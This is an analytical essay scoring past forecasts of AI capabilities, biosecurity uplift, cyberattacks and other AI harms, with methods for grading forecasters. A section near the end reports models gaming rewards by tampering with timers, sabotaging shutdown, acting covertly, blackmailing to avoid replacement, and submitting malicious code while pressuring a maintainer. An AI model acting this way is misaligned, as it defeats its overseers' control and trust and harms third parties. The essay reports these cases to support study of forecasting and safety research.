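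The 2023 respondents still underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. A new survey question asked when AI would solve such a problem, with the Millennium Prize problems as examples, "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved three years after the survey. Whether the proof meets the question's wording depends on how much people helped, but it's hard to see how a forecast of roughly two decades after the first AI bestseller could turn out right.

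### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Benchmarks are standard tests with published scores, which prevents most arguments about what counts as success. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment that Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the scores were in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible.

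Even benchmarks need careful rules about which tools a model may use. A commenter under *AI forecasting two years in* points out that many problems from the American competition AIME become much easier with a powerful calculator, because a simple script can try 1,000 options to find the one that works. A forecaster who assumed the model would work by hand could lose points because it had better tools, even if its mathematics was no better than they predicted.

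Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI performance on three benchmarks and the Olympiad. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
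| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters can easily be excused for one outcome they gave a 10% chance, but less easily for four. Even if one surprise about language models explains all four, the chance of them all happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. That chance was 8.6% in the experts' forecasts and 2.3% in the superforecasters', so both groups were surprised however closely the outcomes were linked.

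The experts did better in every row of the table. Adding the Olympiad to the three benchmarks raises the odds in their favour from about 17:1 to 65:1 if the four questions were independent, but only from 2.6:1 to 2.9:1 if a single surprise explains all four results. The table is therefore strong evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but much weaker evidence that AI experts are better at forecasting AI in general.

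The participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median expert had predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Shorter-term forecasts by people who expected fast progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected human-level AI by 2030.

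| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

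The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two, with the largest error on Cybench. Forecasters who answered later had an advantage, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench while the survey was open. These forecasts also covered about a year, while those in the tournament covered two or three. So we can't conclude that this group would have beaten the tournament's experts on the same questions.

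The forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only about $19 billion, so even a group that was unusually confident about AI underestimated revenue.

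AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25). However, these AI questions may just have been more difficult.

### The expert panel's forecasts

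The monthly LEAP panel should eventually provide the individual records that the older surveys can't. Its early results again show capabilities arriving sooner than the median expert expected.

The most dramatic underestimate was for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of the problems, matching the 2030 forecast almost immediately.

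The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. A reader added that before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. That is a smaller advance than the jump in the best model's score, from one to five, suggests, but the forecast was still far too low.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest "time horizon" that an AI model would reach by the end of the year. Here, a model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

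On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast was only 18 minutes longer, with more than seven months still to go. Stronger models have come out since, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Both dates now look too late, but scoring them requires METR's own measurements, because a model that sometimes finishes a day's work may still fail more than a fifth of the time.

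Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. It has now happened with the Riemann hypothesis. If the chance were the same each year from the end of 2025, the median forecast would imply about a 26% chance by the end of 2030 and only 6% by the end of 2026. The median expert was therefore right that it was more likely than not by 2040, but it happened much sooner than most of the panel would have guessed.

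The experts disagreed widely on this question, which makes it more useful for comparing them. A quarter gave a probability of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Someone who initially trusted two experts equally, one at 81% and the other at 30%, should now favour the first by 2.7 to 1. That is only modest evidence, even though the problem is one of the most famous in mathematics. Here too, each expert's probabilities for several dates would have been more informative.

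### Where the forecasts were too fast

Most of the errors so far are in the same direction, but Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts predicted in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. By 2023, AI hadn't done four of the seven tasks he counted as 50% likely: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. The six tasks it had done that he counted as only 10% likely all involved language, code, speech or images.

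The researchers' most confident mistake was giving AI a 90% chance of beating Angry Birds within six years. Alexander found that it still hadn't done so in 2023. But labs had largely moved on to language models, and a determined team might have been able to beat the game years ago. In that case, the researchers were wrong only under Levermore's rule, which counts public results. Lack of interest is a less convincing excuse for the laundry forecast, because a robot that could fold laundry quickly would be worth a lot of money.

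A researcher's errors can therefore depend on which abilities the organiser asks about. Someone who worked on robots in 2016 may have been too optimistic about their own field and too pessimistic about language models, and an average over all 32 tasks would hide both mistakes. A record used to judge views on AI risk should report results separately for each type of ability, since persuasive writing, hacking and physical work could contribute to very different disasters.

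### From capability to danger

People who expected slow progress have lost some credibility about the speed of AI. That is a reason to doubt their low estimates of catastrophe only if those estimates depended on slow progress.

Suppose two researchers each gave AI a 20% chance of being able to run a research lab by 2030, when they should have said 60%. The first thinks such an AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the second thinks 0.1%. Ignoring other sources of risk, their estimates of catastrophe were 6% and 0.02%. Correcting the shared mistake triples both, to 18% and 0.06%. The researchers were equally wrong about capabilities, but the second can still be unworried because of the 0.1% estimate, which no benchmark has tested.

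The surveys suggest that researchers treat the timing of human-level AI and its risks separately. In the year when the 50% date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, the average probability that Grace and colleagues' respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. These shifts are consistent because the risk question assumes that human-level AI will eventually arrive. An earlier arrival changes the answer only if respondents think it leaves less time to prepare.

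In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, and the group's benchmark forecasts were fairly good. So people who are worried about AI can forecast its progress well, but their worry could still be misplaced.

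Faster progress can even be evidence against a high estimate of danger. If a researcher predicted in 2016 that an AI able to prove major theorems would probably escape human control, and such an AI then arrived without a disaster, she should worry less about that level of ability. Another researcher, who expected danger only from much more capable systems, should worry more, because those systems now look closer. To score either of them on danger, an organiser therefore needs to know beforehand which abilities they thought would be dangerous and what harm they expected to follow.

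## How researchers' forecasts of AI harms have turned out

Researchers have warned about harm from AI for decades but have rarely given a probability and a date. The best record is in biology, where forecasters gave numerical estimates of what AI would be able to do, how much it would help a novice, and how much that help would raise the risk of an epidemic. The first two sets of estimates can now be checked.

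### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028 at 0.3%. The institute also asked about scenarios in which AI had reached certain levels of ability by early 2026. If AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

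Most participants thought AI wouldn't match that team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. OODA Loop, a news site, reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

This mistake about timing matters for the risk estimate too. If one person holds both numbers, they are consistent only if she gives AI at most a 20% chance of matching the team by early 2026, because 0.2 × 1.5% already comes to 0.3%. On learning that AI had matched it, she would have to raise her estimate fivefold or admit that the 1.5% was wrong. (The published figures are medians, so individual experts may have had other combinations.)

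### A trial in which AI helped less than expected

The 1.5% could well have been wrong, because a model that answers questions about experiments may still be little help to someone carrying them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial from the second section, in which novices with language models completed three core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Without human guidance, the 153 participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus.

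Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

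The superforecasters came closest to both results, the virologists were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts were in between. With groups this small, none of the differences the institute tested was statistically significant.

The virologists' biggest mistake, though, was about novices and only partly about AI. Their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The virologists therefore exaggerated AI's effect less when it is measured as a ratio. In percentage points the superforecasters were slightly closer, predicting a gain of 8 points against the virologists' 10. An organiser who wants to score beliefs about AI has to decide beforehand whether to use ratios or percentage points.

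The trial also provides much stronger evidence about the success rates than about the difference between them. Four of the 77 novices with language models succeeded. If their chance of success had been 27%, a result that low would happen about once in a million trials. At 16%, it would happen about once in 280. But Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it, so even the doubling implied by the superforecasters is still possible.

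Participants with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate is close to the ratio implied by the virologists' forecasts.

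Forecasters had some reason to expect a small effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, neither of which found that older models significantly improved people's plans for biological attacks. Many forecasters may have given more weight to recent news that AI was beating virologists on tests. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says the result surprised most experts. The author also points out that a trial measures people's ability to use a model as well as the model itself, and that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong.

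Bad advice from the models explains some of the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 participants with language models had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 who asked for the right materials, which implied a success rate about half as high and made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The forecasts were still wrong for the models of mid-2025, but they might be less wrong for today's.

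### What happened to the risk estimates

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's result and answered again. They estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six (40%) lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary says that "most" revised downwards. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

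That is a small change after such a large surprise, but it is reasonable if novices in a laboratory account for only part of the danger. The starting figure of 0.3% is harder to explain, because AI had by then met the condition under which the median expert in the earlier survey said 1.5%, though the two panels were different.

Knowing how well panelists had predicted the trial would hardly have helped anyone guess how worried they were about an outbreak. The 15 people who predicted the trial best initially gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That gap is tiny next to the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

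The forecasters also gave a median risk estimate of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. They don't expect this soon. Their median prediction is that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Newer trials

On computer-based tasks, novices have gained far more from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better on their own, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

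This study's results differ from the laboratory trial's, even though most of its models were from the same generation. A forecaster asked in early 2025 whether AI would "help novices with biology" could have answered yes or no and found a good trial to support the answer.

Attack planning lies between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model and others used only public tools, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. The graders rated instructions in some of the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit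 only for radiological attacks.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of novices' planning with two models, Kimi K3 and the company's own Beam. Participants with Beam scored lower on a 14-point checklist than those with Kimi K3. That result helped the company decide whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but comparing two models can't measure how much either helps someone who would otherwise have neither. The trial also involved no laboratory work.

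### Underestimated ability, overestimated effect

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do in biology and overestimated what novices could do with it. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar gap between what models can do and how useful products are, and argues that evaluating a model doesn't show whether people will find it useful. Different people made the two sets of biology forecasts, so nobody knows how many individuals would have made both mistakes.

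A forecaster who underestimates AI's capabilities and overestimates their practical effect could look better than one who makes only the second error. Suppose Fay gave AI a 20% chance of matching the virologists by 2025, and Gil was certain that it would. Both thought that such an AI would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and that a weaker one wouldn't raise it at all. Fay therefore expected a gain of 3 points and Gil expected 15. The trial measured a loss of 1.4 points. Gil was right about the capability, but his forecast of the gain was much further off than Fay's. Fay came closer only because her two errors partly cancelled out, so an organiser should score each step separately rather than only the final outcome.

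### Warnings about misuse

Most other warnings about AI harms included no numbers, so they can't be broken into steps like this. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered technology they thought plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, make new kinds possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace.

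Some of the predicted harms had appeared by early 2023. In 2019, fraudsters persuaded a manager at a British energy company to transfer about €220,000 by imitating his boss's voice on the phone. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI, but outsiders had only the insurer's account. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people. Other scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry, had not happened. The forecast was right about the direction, but "cheaper and more common" has no threshold, so a handful of incidents could support it and five years with few incidents would hardly have refuted it.

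OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in February 2019 is easier to judge because it concerned one model. The company held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it couldn't see everything people did with the model. No serious harm has come to light since, and GPT-2 soon became obsolete. The warning was too pessimistic about GPT-2, but as a warning about language models in general it was early. By May 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles.

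According to a June 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, a few researchers bet cocktails on whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before being debunked. No such video came to light, so the sceptics won. The bet specified an event, a threshold and a date, while most published warnings lacked at least one of these.

Similar fears returned before the many elections of 2024. That January, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The consultant behind it admitted his role, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of it. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. AI-made campaign material has since become common. *Fortune*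 reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI-made videos in the US midterm campaign, more than 70% of them without a disclosure. We can't tell from that count whether the videos changed any votes.

### What AI authors worried about in 2023

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The table shows the five that worried the most people, with a rough assessment of each one's status after three years.

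| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern | By late 2026 | How sure is AI's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | Has happened | Clear for the fakes, unclear for their effect on beliefs |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | Known attempts, no proven large shift | Weak |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | No publicly known attack with an AI-designed virus, but more AI-assisted cyberattacks | Good for some cyberattacks |
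| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | Has happened, partly before 2023 | Clear for surveillance, hard to measure for control |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | No agreed answer | Open |

The researchers' answers can't be scored as two out of five right. The period they were asked about runs until 2053, and the scenario at the top of the list was already under way when they answered. They also rated their concern rather than the probability of each scenario. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Someone who felt extreme concern about engineered viruses might have put the chance at 1% or at 90%, so no outcome could prove that person wrong.

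The 2026 study of 272 researchers is more useful in this respect. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in economic damage (InternetUA, *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ*, 2026). One outcome is weak evidence of whether a 12% forecast was well calibrated, but in four years it can at least be recorded.

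### Cyberattacks

Warnings about cyberattacks have held up better than those about elections. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%.

Some striking cases came before the deadline. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had attacked about 30 organisations, using Anthropic's Claude model to carry out most of the operation. The attackers got into only a few of their targets. The evidence for AI's role is unusually good because Anthropic could see the attackers' use of its system, but the link to China rests on the company's judgment.

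The sharp rise came later, in autumn 2026. In November the same British agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, *CyberScoop* reported. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. According to *Nippon.com*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring rate. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the figure includes breaches of every kind, and nobody has published an estimate of how many would have happened without AI.

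The 2024 forecast should probably count as correct, since AI very likely caused at least some increase before January 2026. But the agency hadn't said how it would measure volume or separate AI's contribution from other causes. If "increase" meant a rise as obvious as this autumn's, the forecast was about eight months too early. Brundage and colleagues' expectation that attacks would become cheaper and more common also looks right, but more than three years after their five-year horizon ended.

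### Predictions about how models would behave

Other researchers predicted that AI systems would misbehave without anyone telling them to. Most of these predictions specified a behaviour and a reason for it, but no date. Evaluators have since tested for these behaviours.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that systems would find ways to earn a reward without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees might close its eyes. In June 2025, METR reported that when it asked o3 to speed up a program, the model sometimes tampered with the timer instead. METR found such cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios, which ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's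 GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 2016 warning was right that models would cheat, but it included no estimate of how often, and the measured rate depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would try to avoid being shut down, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Zador and LeCun replied in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to survive comes from evolution and that machines would have it only if people built it in. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, told models that their computer would shut down before they had finished a series of mathematics problems. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

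Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the sabotage stopped when they made it completely clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The sabotage appears to support Omohundro, but the models may have been confused about which instruction mattered more. That would still be a safety problem, though a different one from a drive to survive.

Deception is harder to test because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects it is being watched. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which described a system that cooperates during training so that nobody changes its goals. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 acted covertly in 13% of test runs, for instance by withholding relevant information. Special training reduced the rate to 0.4% but also made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which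 may explain part of the improvement. The problem has since grown. In a British government evaluation reported in December 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

Sceptics say that none of this is harm. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the research to the 1970s experiments on ape language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. Researchers design many of the tests to elicit misbehaviour, and sometimes leave the model few other ways to reach its goal. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did this in 55% of the runs where its output stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the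 situation was a test. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

As sceptics say, a high rate in a staged test can't be read as a rate of real incidents, but the line between the two has become less clear. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. A forecaster could reasonably count this as a hit for "deception by an AI system outside a simulation", but not for "damage".

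AI researchers have also attached probabilities to forecasts of this kind. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Because a single system is enough, several of these questions could be settled long before 2043 if the traits are read broadly, much as labs' own reports seem to have settled the question about deceptive AI described earlier. For 2028, 61% of respondents gave less than a 40% chance that users of typical leading systems will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Scoring that forecast will require someone to decide what counts as a true reason.

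### Why harms are harder to score than capabilities

A benchmark forecast can turn out too high or too low, but a vague warning of harm can only be confirmed or remain open. If a researcher says that AI will make fraud worse, one bad case seems to confirm the warning, while a quiet year leaves it open. An organiser who marked which of these warnings had "come true" would give everyone who issued them a good score. Vagueness also helps sceptics, who can keep saying there is "no evidence of serious harm" after many incidents if nobody has defined "serious".

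The rate of harm is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse AI, whereas a benchmark has a fixed number of questions. Suppose ten novices each attempt something dangerous that has a 5% chance of success without AI and 10% with it. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if AI doesn't help, and 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, if it doubles their chances. Ten failures would favour "AI doesn't help" by only 1.7 to 1, even if we knew there had been exactly ten attempts. In practice, we usually hear about the successes and a few of the arrests. For cyberattacks, a rise in reports can also come from better detection or stricter reporting rules.

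Warnings can also prevent the harms they predict. Suppose a researcher says that each of 100 dangers has a 20% chance of happening if nobody acts. People listen, and their precautions cut the chance to 12%, so 12 of the dangers happen. Her record shows 20% forecasts that came true 12% of the time. She seems to have exaggerated, even though her forecasts were right and her warnings prevented eight of the harms.

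Anyone whose warning fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. To judge that claim, we have to ask what precautions people took in response, and whether the harm followed where they didn't take them or had stopped. GPT-2 is a good test because OpenAI's precaution ended after nine months, when the full model became available to everybody. The release still didn't lead to the feared wave of misuse, so prevention can't be the main reason the warning failed, although the delay may have given other people time to prepare.

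In biology, companies have added safeguards against dangerous questions, partly because of the warnings. METR's essay recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed, since they take months to develop. Building them early is sensible policy, but it makes the warnings harder to score. If no attack happens, that could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the danger was small. The safeguards are a poor explanation for the absence of an attack in 2025, because 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards.

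Forecasters can protect themselves by giving one probability for a world with precautions and another for a world without them. The 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% with existing precautions and above 20% without them. The biosecurity experts also named the measures. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, they put the median yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If AI gains that ability and both measures are in place, the 1.25% can never be scored, and evidence for it will have to come from trials and from comparisons with places that lack the precautions.

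## Judging one researcher's public record

People often decide whose warnings about AI to believe by reputation. One researcher is known for foreseeing chatbots, another for being wrong about radiologists. These reputations usually come from a few memorable statements. Checking them means grading essays, interviews and bets that weren't intended as survey answers.

### Collecting and coding the statements

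The grader first chooses a period and a set of sources, then collects every forecast in them, including the dull ones. Some are easy to overlook. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) searched a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo by hand, and also used OpenAI's o3-mini model to search part of it. The model overlooked whole passages, but it found two forecasts that the manual search had missed, one of them in an aside containing the words "I predict".

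The next step is to write down what would make each statement correct, before looking up the outcome. Anyone grading past years already knows roughly what happened, so it is better for one person to write the criteria from the statements alone and for two others to do the grading. The graders shouldn't see each other's marks or, where possible, the speaker's name.

Two graders are necessary because sensible people disagree about the same record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that human-level AI would arrive by 2027. *How did Leo do?* (Harris, 2026) called revenue his clearest miss, because he had expected a company to be earning $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two wasn't bad. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) said his clearest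 miss was the claim that open-source models would fade. It also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which other graders should do too.

Graders should publish how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If two graders each mark half the statements as correct at random, they will agree half the time. In that case, agreement on 80% of statements is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

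The graders also need a fixed list matching words to probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, later found that the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase meant anything from 20% to 80%. British intelligence now defines "likely" as 55% to 75%. A grader who adopts that range should score forecasts at both ends. If a researcher calls ten events "likely" and only three happen, the Brier score is 0.27 at 55% and 0.41 at 75%. Many forecasts contain no such word, and the grader shouldn't invent a probability for them.

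Finally, the grader compares the forecasts with what informed people expected at the time, since predicting what everyone expected deserves little credit. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* gives each forecast 0 to 2 points for correctness and multiplies them by a difficulty rating, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). But the grader rates difficulty after learning the answer, when a success may look easier to foresee than it was, so a survey from the time is a better baseline. The scheme also favours long shots, because a wrong forecast scores zero however bold it was. A forecast of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of coming true earns 0.3 × 2 × 5 = 3 points on average, while a certainty of difficulty 1 earns 2.

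### A coding mistake that lasted

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

The comparison with non-experts contained an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) points out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people reached their predictions, where one option was "expert authority", roughly meaning an expert's unexplained intuition. That label appeared 62 times, exactly the number of experts they reported. Experts who gave reasons therefore counted as non-experts, and five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil,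 were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was wrong, and Armstrong then compared the groups properly.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, although each has few predictions. The difference doesn't show that the experts know more. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The correction doesn't affect the rest of the original finding, which is that experts contradicted each other. Sarma and colleagues repeated the faulty comparison in 2026, ten years after the correction.

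### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to look up old forecasts after a disaster rather than after a quiet year. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this makes forecasters who habitually predict disaster look skilled.

Suppose Hal gives each of 100 possible AI disasters a 90% chance. Ida gives ten of them a 40% chance each and the other 90 a 1% chance each. Five disasters happen, four from Ida's first group and one from her second.

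| Forecaster | Brier score on the five disasters | Brier score on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Ida | 0.48 | 0.03 |

A journalist who interviews whoever predicted a disaster will always pick Hal, but his forecasts were almost worthless because 95 of the disasters he expected never happened.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything anyone could know in advance, and an "extremist" added the same large amount to each of that forecaster's forecasts. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times the first forecaster's (6.96 against 0.67). On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

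Grouping the forecasts by stated probability instead of by outcome fixes this. Events that Hal gave a 90% chance happened 5% of the time, while events that Ida gave a 40% chance happened 40% of the time.

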